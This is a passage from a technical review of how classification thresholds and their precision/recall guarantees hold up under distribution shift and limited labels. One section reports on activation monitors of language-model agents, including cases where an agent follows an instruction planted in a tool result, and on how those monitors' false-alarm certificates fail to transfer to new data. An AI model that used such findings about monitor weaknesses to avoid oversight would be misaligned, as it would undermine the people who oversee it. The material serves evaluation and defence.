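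Real groups can differ by more than a constant. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 in a Swiss screening programme. After adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, the average score was about 6 on Philips machines and about 16 on Siemens and GE machines. With a common threshold of 23, the system caught 66% of cancers on Philips machines and 90.5% on each of the other two. The thresholds that maximised sensitivity plus specificity were 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens.

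With these separate thresholds, the system flagged 12.7% of mammograms instead of 18.6%, and overall sensitivity rose slightly, from 83.8% to 85.4%. Precision, calculated from the reported counts, rose from about 2.6% to 3.9%. But sensitivity on the Philips machines was still only 77%, and Blum and colleagues suggest that AI may have to be withdrawn from some devices. These figures probably overstate the gains a little, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data. Using separate thresholds also changes the decision rule, which now requires knowing each input's group.

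### Why calibrated scores are not enough

When scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the inputs scoring 0.8 are positive, we can estimate precision and recall without labels. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) estimates F1 this way. It sums the scores above the threshold to get the expected number of true positives, and the scores below it to get the expected number of false negatives. Estimated recall is therefore the sum of the scores above the threshold divided by the sum of all scores, and estimated precision is the mean of the scores above the threshold.

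Both quantities depend on how many inputs receive each score, which can change even if every score stays correct. Suppose 20% of the source inputs score 0.95 and the other 80% score 0.02. In the new data, 10% score 0.95, 20% score 0.5 and 70% score 0.02. The scores are calibrated in both. The possible thresholds give:

| Data | Scores flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
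| Source | All | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| New | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| New | 0.95 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| New | All | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Flagging the inputs that score 0.95 meets both 0.9 targets on the source data, but no threshold meets both on the new data. Prevalence has barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.209. The targets can't both be met because nearly half the positives in the new data score 0.5, and half the inputs with that score are negative.

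If each score is the exact probability of a positive given the full input, ranking inputs by score gives the best possible ROC curve. In that case, no other classifier using the same inputs can meet the targets either, so meeting them would require more informative inputs.

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, describes covariate shift as "rather benign in principle", because the classifier needs no change. This is right for people who need accurate probabilities or who choose a threshold by the costs of errors. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that, when scores are calibrated within each group, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the same in all groups and depends only on the costs of the two errors. If a missed positive costs nine times as much as a false alarm, that threshold is 0.1 whatever the mix of inputs. However,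 whether any threshold meets a joint target for precision and recall does depend on the mix.

Covariate shift can also break calibration. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to two kinds of message, one with a 90% chance of being harmful and the other with a 50% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, the score is calibrated. If the second kind becomes three times as common as the first, only 60% of the messages that score 0.7 are harmful.

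*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that calibration carries over under covariate shift exactly when the average true probability at every score is the same in the source and new data. This can hold even if the inputs change greatly. In one of the paper's examples, the input is a single number, and the new data mirror the source data around zero. Both the score and the true probability depend only on the number's distance from zero, so the frequency of positives at each score does not change. Operators can rarely check the condition directly, because they do not know the true probabilities.

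### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Label shift changes the probability of a positive for any input whose class is uncertain, so it disturbs calibration even when the classifier is the best possible one. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which such a classifier is calibrated on the source data but needs correction on the new data. If the new prevalence is known, the standard correction follows from Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, the probability of a positive divided by the probability of a negative:

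new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

When prevalence falls from 0.2 to 0.02, its odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0204, so the correction multiplies every input's odds by about 0.082. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and the correction reduces them to 0.73, which is a probability of 0.42.

As Tasche points out, this correction is strictly increasing, so it changes precision and recall only by moving the threshold. In the worked example, an input with a raw score of 2.22 has a 56% chance of being positive at a prevalence of 0.2 and a 9.5% chance at 0.02. If the operator keeps flagging inputs at 56% after the correction, the equivalent threshold on the raw scores rises from 2.22 to 2.93. Precision improves from 0.58 to 0.897, while recall falls from 0.90 to 0.71. This may be a better compromise, but no threshold on the corrected scores meets both targets.

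The correction also preserves errors in the original scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that it leaves an error in the log-odds the same size but can increase or reduce the error in the probability. Suppose inputs that score 0.9 are positive only 80% of the time. After the same fall in prevalence, their corrected score is 0.42 but only 25% are positive, so the error grows from 10 percentage points to about 18. Operators who estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled scores also need calibrated scores, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident.

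Temperature scaling cannot replace the correction, because it divides the log-odds by a constant, while a change in prevalence adds a constant to them. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) therefore includes an additive term in its recalibration method for medical images.

If more than prevalence has changed, the correction can go wrong. Tasche gives an example in which prevalence rises from 1% to 5%, but the new scores do not fit any mixture of the source positives and negatives. The corrected scores should average 5%, but they average 6%. An operator with a reliable estimate of prevalence can compare it with the average corrected score without needing labels.

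Passing the check does not show whether a joint target is attainable. Tasche tried seven other recalibration methods on the same example, and each produced scores averaging 5% or very close to it. Yet the AUROC, calculated as if those scores were true probabilities, ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The distribution of unlabelled scores and the new prevalence were the same throughout, so they cannot determine how well the classifier separates the classes. Whether the target is attainable therefore depends on which kind of shift the operator assumes.

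### When the labels change meaning

Concept shift changes which inputs count as positive, so it can change the ROC curve and make the scores miscalibrated. Suppose, in the worked example, that a new rule makes a sixteenth of the former negatives positive, regardless of their scores. Positives now make up 25% of inputs, and a fifth of them have scores centred on 0. At the carried-over threshold, precision is about 0.95, slightly higher than before, but recall is only 0.72. Raising recall to 0.9 requires lowering the threshold to about 0, which reduces precision to about 0.38.

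Concept shift can also make a target easier to meet. If a narrower labeling rule made every positive that scores below 2.22 a negative, the carried-over threshold would have a recall of 1, and its precision would still be 0.94.

Between these extremes, a new definition may change how likely inputs are to be positive but not their order from least to most likely. Tasche discusses a general assumption of this kind, called covariate shift with posterior drift, under which the new probability is a strictly increasing function of the old one. If the original scores ranked the inputs by their true probability, they still give the best possible ranking, and recalibration can turn them back into probabilities. The ROC curve can still be worse than before, so there may be no threshold that meets both targets. Tasche calls the assumption a strong one that may hold less often than people would hope.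 Checking it requires labels that follow the new definition, as does finding a new threshold after concept shift.

The table gives the highest precision available at a recall of at least 0.9 in each example, where the precision target is also 0.9.

| Shift | What moves | Highest precision | Can a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 1 | The score scale | 0.94 | Yes, it restores both precision and recall |
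| Prevalence falls to 0.02 (label shift) | Precision at every threshold, but not the ROC curve | 0.58 | Only if prevalence is at least 0.117 |
| The positives' mean falls to 2.5 | The ROC curve | 0.67 | Not at this prevalence, which would have to be at least 0.53 |
| A second group scores 2 points higher | The pooled ROC curve, but not the curve within each group | 0.63 | A common threshold cannot, but separate ones can |
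| More inputs get middling scores (covariate shift, scores still calibrated) | The mix of scores, and with it the ROC curve | 0.65 | No, and neither can another classifier if the scores are exact probabilities given the inputs |
| Some low-scoring negatives become positives (concept shift) | The labels, the ROC curve and calibration | 0.38 | Not in this example, though it can after other changes of definition |

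## What a limited labelled sample can prove

The calculations so far assume that recall, precision and prevalence in the new data are known. An operator usually has only a labelled sample, whose rates differ from the true ones by chance. The sample can prove that a particular threshold meets a given joint target, prove that no threshold can, or be too limited to prove either.

The harmful-message detector illustrates all three findings. Suppose its 1,000 labelled messages are a random sample of the new data, and the developer chose thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 before seeing any labels.

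| Joint target | Evidence from the sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.7, recall 0.6 | At 0.7, true precision is at least 0.75 and true recall at least 0.62 | Met |
| Precision 0.8, recall 0.7 | At 0.7, sample precision is 0.83 and sample recall 0.70, but the true values could be 0.75 and 0.62 | The data cannot tell |
| Precision 0.9, recall 0.9 | At 0.5, true recall is at most 0.87, and at any lower threshold precision is at most 0.79 | No threshold can meet it |

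The lower limits in the first two rows are one-sided 95% confidence limits. Checking two targets at one threshold needs no further correction, because if the threshold actually misses a target, the check on that target wrongly passes at most 5% of the time, whatever the result of the other check. *ACTIS* (2026), on filtering data with language models, certifies its targets with a similar pair of tests, one for recall and one for precision.

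The last row covers every threshold, using results from just one. At 0.5 the detector catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages, which puts the upper limit on true recall below 0.9, so 0.5 and all higher thresholds miss the recall target. A lower threshold might catch every harmful message, but it would also flag at least the 40 harmless messages flagged at 0.5. Its precision in the sample is therefore at most 100/140, or about 0.71, and its true precision is at most 0.79 after allowing for sampling error. Each limit in this row holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95%.

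### Why the best threshold in a sample looks too good

If no threshold is fixed in advance, the natural step is to try them all on the labelled sample and keep the best. Part of that threshold's measured advantage is due to chance, because the search favours thresholds that happen to perform well on this particular sample.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect in data from real patients. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as a complete population. They drew 1,000 random samples from it at each of several sizes and chose the cutoff that maximised sensitivity plus specificity in each sample. They then compared the sample's accuracy at that cutoff with the population's accuracy at its own best cutoff.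 Samples of 100 participants overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points, samples of 200 by 4.9, samples of 500 by 2.2 and samples of 1,000 by 1.8. Specificity stayed within one point of the population's. This would be expected, because a sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression from whom to estimate sensitivity.

An oracle threshold that meets a joint target on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the target is attainable. Failing to find one is stronger evidence that the target is unattainable, because the search could pick whichever threshold did best on that sample. But a near miss can still be due to chance. If the recall target is 0.9 and the only threshold that meets both targets has a true recall of exactly 0.9, measured recall there will be below 0.9 in about half of all samples, and the search may find no threshold that passes.

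A developer can search over many candidate thresholds and still make a valid claim if the test accounts for how many were tried. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) shows that, for a simple selection rule, the bound on the chance of missing a precision target grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Dividing the allowed chance of missing the target among the candidates corrects for this but makes each check stricter. In the paper's example, the corrected rule selects a threshold with 66% recall, although one with 83% recall would also have met the precision target.

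*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) allows a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of 315 rules for accepting an image classifier's predictions, and splits that chance equally among the rules. A single rule fixed in advance needs 59 accepted images with no errors to certify an error rate of at most 5%. By the same arithmetic, each of the 315 rules needs at least 171, because its allowed chance of wrongful certification is smaller. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scoring methods could not certify any rule at that level, and Gogulapati reported them as "not certified" instead of giving them an error rate of zero.

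Learn then Test tests thresholds in a fixed order, so it doesn't have to divide the allowance among them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a version that starts at the highest threshold, works down, and stops at the first failure. It skips thresholds that flag too few items to pass even if every flagged item is positive. For a precision target of 0.9 at 95% confidence, a threshold must flag at least 29 items to be tested.

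Stopping at the first failure can miss a threshold that would pass when precision dips at the top of the score range, as it does for the harmful-message detector. With a precision target of 0.7, the threshold of 0.95 fails because 18 of 22 flagged messages are harmful, and a true precision of 0.7 would produce at least that many 16% of the time. The search would stop there and certify nothing, although 0.9 would have passed easily, with 45 of 50 flagged messages harmful.

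### A band around the whole curve

A confidence band covers all thresholds at once, so the developer can look anywhere on the curve afterwards. The usual tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the score distribution in a sample can stray from the true one at any point. *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (2026) applies it to positives and negatives separately. With probability of at least 1 − d, every observed rate is within

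√(log(4/d) / 2n)

of the true one, where n is the number of labelled positives for recall and the number of labelled negatives for the false-positive rate.

To show that no threshold meets both targets, the developer adds the margin to recall and subtracts it from the false-positive rate at every threshold. If none of these optimistic pairs of rates falls in the target region of the ROC plot, no threshold meets both targets. The developer must know the prevalence, because the region's boundary depends on it.

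With 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones, the detector's 95% confidence band has a margin of 0.148 for recall and 0.049 for the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, true recall could then be 0.95 and the false-positive rate zero, so the band cannot rule out that precision and recall both reach 0.9. A sample ten times as large with the same rates could rule this out. The argument from a single threshold ruled it out with the original 1,000 messages, which is a good reason to commit to a threshold before labelling.

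The band is weak partly because its width is constant. A margin of 0.049 is reasonable near a false-positive rate of 0.5, but it is more than twice the rates below 0.02 that matter here. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) notes that standard bands are wider than necessary, especially at the extremes, and recommends a kind that is harder to compute but much narrower there. For precision, *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds* (2020) derives bands whose width depends on how many items a threshold flags. Many people instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the data. It is easy to apply to a ROC curve, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance* (2024) warns that it often lacks guarantees and tends to understate the uncertainty.

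### How many negatives a false-positive limit needs

When positives are rare, meeting a precision target requires a very low false-positive rate, and certifying that a threshold stays below such a low limit takes many negatives. Let a be the limit and d the acceptable chance that the certification is wrong. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n independently drawn negatives and flags only inputs that score higher.

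Consider the score that a share a of all negatives exceed. The threshold breaks the limit only if it lies below that score, which requires all n labelled negatives to have missed the top share a. Each misses it with probability 1 − a, so the chance that all do is (1 − a)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below d requires

n ≥ log d / log(1 − a).

No lower threshold taken from the same negatives can do better, so this is the minimum for the method. At 95% confidence it gives:

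| False-positive limit | Negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If prevalence is 1% and the precision and recall targets are both 0.9, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.1% at a recall of 0.9, so the developer needs nearly 3,000 labelled negatives.

The formula comes from *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016), which also gives the general rule for larger samples. If the limit is a and the threshold is the r-th highest of n negative scores, the chance of breaking the limit is at most the chance that fewer than r of the n negatives fall in the top share a. With 100 negatives and a 5% limit, the developer can use the second-highest score.

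This is stricter than the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose observed false-positive rate is within the limit. Tong and colleagues simulated that practice on 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with a 5% limit. Only about half the resulting thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

A threshold set with the minimum number of negatives is valid but may not be useful. In the earlier example with normal scores, where negatives have a mean of 0 and positives a mean of 3.5, the threshold with a true false-positive rate of exactly 0.1% has a recall of 0.66. A threshold at the highest score among 2,995 negatives, typically about 3.5, has a recall of only 0.50. With more negatives, the developer could lower the threshold and recover most of the lost recall.

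The same argument works for recall with the roles reversed. If the threshold is the lowest score among 29 positives, recall is at least 0.9 with 95% confidence. A joint target gives two certified cut-offs, a floor from the negatives and a ceiling from the positives. If the floor is below the ceiling, any threshold between them meets both limits. At a known prevalence of 0.1 with both targets at 0.9, this takes at least 331 negatives and 36 positives, because each certificate needs 97.5% confidence. If the floor is above the ceiling, no threshold can be certified from the sample, but one that meets both targets may still exist.

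### Precision depends on the sample's prevalence

Developers often label equal numbers of positives and negatives, since a random sample may contain few positives. Such a sample gives valid estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, but not of precision. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's precision is 0.67 at the true prevalence of 0.1 but would appear to be 0.95 in a balanced sample. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* makes the same point about medical studies that recruit extra patients with the disease, and recommends calculating precision from recall, the false-positive rate and the true prevalence.

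That prevalence usually has to be estimated too. If 100 of 1,000 randomly sampled messages are positive, the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.12. Even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate were known exactly, its precision could then be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.71. With a random sample, it is simpler to estimate precision directly as the share of flagged messages that are positive, which takes prevalence into account automatically.

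Precision depends on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, so its uncertainty depends on the relative error in each. Brabec and colleagues therefore express this uncertainty using the coefficients of variation of the two rates. A count of 40 false positives has a relative error of roughly 16%, while a count of 4 has one of about 50%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 4,000 negatives would contain only about 4 false positives.

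### Four tests of activation monitors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied the minimum-sample formula to activation monitors, classifiers that use a language model's internal states to predict unsafe behaviour or other properties. Gao set limits of 5% and 10% on false alarms, chose thresholds certified at 95% confidence, and required a recall of at least 0.80 at each limit. Gao did not set a separate target for precision.

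The four tests used different data. Models Under Pressure contains high-stakes and ordinary requests. In LASR, the monitor predicts whether a model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an AI agent reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent will fail a task in a web browser. The results for the main activation monitor were:

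| Test | Negatives for setting thresholds | AUROC | Recall at 5% threshold | Recall at 10% threshold | False alarms at 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 2.0% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao attributes the failures to three problems. One is tail identifiability, or whether there are enough negatives to certify a threshold at all. ST-WebAgentBench had 23 negatives, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate of zero therefore does not measure its quality.

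Tail separability is whether a valid threshold catches enough positives. LASR had plenty of negatives, but recall at the certified 5% threshold was only 0.72. An uncertified threshold set at the observed 5% rate would have raised recall only to 0.75. Adding text-based features to the monitor for Models Under Pressure increased its AUROC to 0.957, but recall at the certified thresholds was still only 0.64 and 0.74.

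Transport is whether the threshold keeps its error rate on new data. On AgentDojo, the 10% threshold came with a 95% assurance that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for the monitor that also used text. The activation monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would be about 0.002 if the calibration and test cases had the same distribution. More calibration data would not have fixed this, because they would have come from the wrong distribution.

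At the activation monitor's 10% threshold on AgentDojo, Gao's confidence intervals put true recall at no more than 0.69 and the true false-alarm rate at no less than 10.6%. The threshold transferred badly, and if the test cases count as independent, the earlier argument from a single threshold shows that no other threshold on this monitor could have reached a recall of 0.80 within the 10% limit either.

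The widest gap between ranking and detection came from a secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the model's internal states over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold, so its true recall there is probably below 8%. However, the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the detection count covers cases in which the agent made ten attempts. Gao also labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because it fell short of the 40 positive cases the protocol called for.

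The choice of unit matters because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a safe task has n independent attempts and each raises a false alarm with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, this is 22.6% for five attempts, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Attempts are rarely independent, and without that assumption the probability can be anywhere from p to the smaller of np and 1.

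Gao avoids the problem by taking the highest safe score in each case and setting the threshold on those maxima. This needs no assumption about how attempts within a case are related, but the 59 negatives must then be 59 separate cases, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. An operator also can't assume that a threshold set for ten attempts will give the same results for one. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with one attempt per case, a text-only monitor caught 36% of positive cases at the 5% threshold, compared with 5% with ten attempts.

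### Guarantees that survive a shift

Conformal methods set thresholds by ranking a new input's score among the scores of labelled examples. To limit false positives to a chosen rate a, the method counts the labelled negatives that score at least as high as the new input, adds one, and divides by the number of labelled negatives plus one. It flags the input if the result is at most a. If the new negatives are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance of flagging a new negative is at most a, whatever the distribution of the scores.

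The conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so it is weaker than the guarantee behind the minimum-sample formula. Conformal calibration needs only 19 negatives for a 5% limit on the false-positive rate, but about 38% of thresholds set from 19 negatives have a true rate above 5%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example in which the stated limit holds for only 56% of samples.

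*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on emails with a 1% limit on the false-positive rate. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, an ordinary threshold set on validation data gave a false-positive rate of 4.0%. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced the rate to 0.8%, but recall fell from 0.938 to 0.875. With GPT-4o, which returned only ten different scores, calibration gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of only 0.564. Both results met the guaranteed limit on false positives, but the method does not guarantee any level of recall.

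Bista and colleagues explain that if the negatives change, the guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate rises from a to a + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new negatives, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a BERT classifier to a 1% limit on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin, the actual false-positive rate was 2.1%.

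This kind of added error does the most damage when the limit is small, as it must be when positives are rare. With a limit of 0.1% and ε of 0.01, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the limit. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more general bound, also in terms of total variation, for predictions whose data need not be exchangeable. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the distributions' densities.

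Only the share of negatives scoring above a threshold matters, so the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is enough for a bound. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) shows that this distance generally gives tighter bounds. Estimating it for negatives still requires labelled negatives from the new data.

When only prevalence changes, precision can still have a limited guarantee, in the form of a limit on the expected share of negatives among selected candidates. The selection procedure that Choi analyses can exceed that limit if negatives become more common. A variant that compares candidates only with labelled negatives, ignoring how common negatives were in the source data, stays within the limit at any prevalence, provided the negatives' scores have the same distribution as before.

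The variant can do this partly because it may select nothing. With 2,000 candidates, a 10% limit and 199 labelled negatives, it must select at least 100 candidates or none. If there are only a few dozen positives, any selection of that size is mostly negatives, so it must usually select none to keep its average within the limit. Choi calculates that when 1% of candidates are positive, near-complete recall in a large pool requires at least 900 labelled negatives, even with a perfect score.

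More labelled negatives also make the procedure more sensitive to changes in negatives' scores, because it can then make smaller selections, which a few high-scoring negatives can dominate. In Choi's worst-case example, with 999 labelled negatives and 1.5% of the new negatives scoring unusually high, the expected share of negatives among the selections is at least 82%, against a limit of 10%. A random labelled sample from the new data restores the guarantee. If the old negatives may be unrepresentative, adding them to this sample with Choi's correction never selects a candidate that the new sample alone would not select.

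### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Unlabelled inputs from the new data are usually plentiful, but as Tasche's example showed, they do not determine how well a classifier separates the classes, even when the prevalence is known. This can leave it unclear whether any threshold meets both targets. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new messages are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1, and that 100 of the 1,000 score 0.95, another 100 score 0.6 and the other 800 score 0.05. If the harmful messages are exactly those scoring 0.95, a threshold of 0.95 gives a precision and recall of 1. But if they are half of the messages at 0.95 and half of those at 0.6, no threshold has a precision above 0.5.

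Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which must include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, within every class. This requires a separate threshold for each class. They construct two versions of the new data with identical inputs, one of which assigns a class to an extra region of those inputs. The two versions need different thresholds, and neither labelled source data nor any number of unlabelled new inputs can distinguish them. A method that must work for both therefore has to return larger sets than one of them needs.

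In experiments by Han and colleagues, labels from the source data helped with some shifts and not others. When a classifier moved from clip art to photographs, setting a separate threshold for each class on source data raised the worst class's rate of correct inclusion from 0.19 to 0.86. For a shift between two collections of human movement recordings, the same method left the worst class's rate at practically zero. They note that it was impossible to tell in advance from the source thresholds alone which would happen.

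The paper also shows that finding the right thresholds to within a tolerance of ε takes a number of new labels proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many. With K classes and equal numbers of labels from each, the number needed per class also grows with log K. These are worst-case lower limits for any method, and a simple labelled audit achieves the same rate.

Earlier impossibility results concern training a classifier for new data, which is harder than resetting a threshold. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a 2012 theorem by Ben-David and Urner about problems where the old and new inputs are similar and one labelled example from the new data would be enough to find a good classifier. Without that label, no fixed amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough for all such problems, even when the set of candidate classifiers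 is very simple.

Assumptions about the shift can make up for missing labels. Under pure label shift, the source ROC curve still holds, so an operator who can estimate the new prevalence only has to compare it with the break-even value. Han and colleagues say that assuming covariate shift, or a limit on how far the distribution can move, may also be enough.

Unlabelled data can also rule out thresholds if the prevalence is known. The share of inputs that a threshold flags equals recall × prevalence / precision. To meet a recall target R and a precision target P, this share must lie between R × prevalence and prevalence / P. At a prevalence of 0.1 with both targets at 0.9, a threshold must flag between 9% and 11.1% of inputs. The harmful-message detector flags 8.4% at a threshold of 0.7 and 12% at 0.5, so if only the six thresholds in the earlier table were available, the flagged shares alone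 would show that none meets both targets. If a threshold's flagged share falls within the range, labels are still needed to show whether it flags the right inputs.

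## Experiments that carry a threshold to new data

To test directly how a threshold performs on new data, researchers train a classifier, choose a threshold on source data, freeze both, and measure the error rates on labelled data from somewhere else. Gao's AgentDojo test, in which a threshold certified for 10% false alarms gave 18.7%, used this design. Other researchers have used it, or close variants, on medical images, malicious prompts and descriptions of possible rule-breaking.

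An experiment of this kind measures precision and recall at only one threshold, so it shows whether that threshold misses either target on the new data but usually not whether every threshold would. Finding that out generally requires trying other thresholds on the new data with its labels, though occasionally the results at one threshold are bad enough to rule out all the others.

These experiments rarely set a joint target for precision and recall. They usually report F1, balanced accuracy or recall at a limit on false positives, so checking their results against a joint target requires converting the metrics and sometimes assuming a prevalence.

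### When only prevalence changes

In 2023, Godau and colleagues trained a neural network for each of 30 public medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They then subsampled held-out images to create test sets with increasingly unequal class sizes. The classes were equally common in the development test set, while in the most skewed new sets the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. Subsampling changes only how common each class is, so the new sets differ from the development set by label shift alone.

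For the 24 two-class tasks, the researchers compared two decision rules with the best possible rule on each new dataset. One rule picks the class with the higher score, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The other uses a cutoff tuned on the balanced development data. Without recalibration, neither rule stayed close to the best as the classes became more imbalanced. The F1 of uncalibrated networks differed by up to 0.46 between the development data and the most imbalanced data.

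Godau and colleagues' method requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labels. It fits a temperature and an additive term to labelled source data, after weighting each class by how much more or less common it will be in the new data. Predicting the class with the higher recalibrated score cut expected cost by 25% on average, with all errors weighted equally. The method still worked when the researchers added noise to the prevalence estimates. With temperature scaling alone, the scores became more miscalibrated as prevalence moved further from its value in the source data.

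With two classes, this recalibration is strictly increasing, so the entire saving comes from a better threshold, and if no threshold met both the precision and recall targets before recalibration, none does afterward.

Few researchers seem to have considered the problem at the time. Godau and colleagues checked 53 papers that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

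### When the images change as well

Real data seldom change only in prevalence. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tested nine classifiers that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, using a popular public dataset with an official test set. They set aside 770 validation images from the rest of the data, with no patient in both training and validation, and chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on those images. They then applied it to the 618 official test images.

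To check whether the test images differed from the training pool, the researchers trained another classifier to tell them apart. It had an AUROC of 0.697 overall and 0.898 on X-rays without pneumonia. When the same method was used to distinguish the study's own training and validation images, the AUROC was 0.542. The validation set therefore represented the test set poorly, although it closely resembled the training data. The dataset's documentation does not explain why the test images differ.

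Replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with the validation threshold raised balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), averaged over the classifiers, by 0.090, to 0.787. An oracle threshold chosen with the test labels raised it by another 0.083, to 0.870. Tuning on the source data therefore closed only about half of the gap between the default and oracle thresholds.

The carried-over thresholds were too low. At its validation threshold, ViT-B/16, the classifier with the highest AUROC, caught 99.6% of pneumonia cases but also flagged 37% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Pneumonia is present in 62.5% of the test images, so ViT-B/16's precision was about 0.82. The highest precision among the nine classifiers, calculated the same way, was 0.83. If the target had been 0.9 for both precision and recall, all nine would have missed it on precision.

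Another threshold might still have met both 0.9 targets. At this prevalence, the attainability condition implies that any such threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.867. The average oracle balanced accuracy of 0.870 is just above that, so it doesn't settle whether such a threshold existed.

Vangala and colleagues also tried a third threshold, set so that the share of test images flagged matched the share with pneumonia, which makes precision and recall equal. Balanced accuracy at this threshold averaged 0.863, which works out to a precision and recall of about 0.90 each. The average classifier was therefore close to meeting the joint target, and the better ones probably could meet it, so most of the failure came from the threshold.

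Matching the prevalence recovered 92% of the gap between the validation threshold and the oracle without using individual test labels. The researchers present this only as a sensitivity analysis, because an operator may not have a reliable estimate of the new prevalence.

Temperature scaling did much less. Fitting a temperature on the validation images lowered expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.172 to 0.169, but the error rose in 9 of 26 runs. This is unsurprising because the validation images contain no information about how the test images differ.

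The study also shows how a badly chosen test set can hide a threshold's failure to transfer. The researchers trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions and file size. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the training pool but 0.496, no better than guessing, on the official test set. Anyone who pooled all the images and split them at random would have chosen and tested a threshold on data with much the same artefacts, and it might have seemed to transfer well. The experiment shows that these artefacts were available to learn, but it does not prove that the nine image classifiers relied on them.

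### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this problem by holding out one dataset at a time. The classifiers use a language model's internal activations to predict whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin started with 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, and merged two of them to leave 17. For each dataset, Fomin trained a classifier on the other 16 and tested it on the one held out.

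With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, but fell to 0.912 on held-out datasets. It fell by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B and by 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen models.

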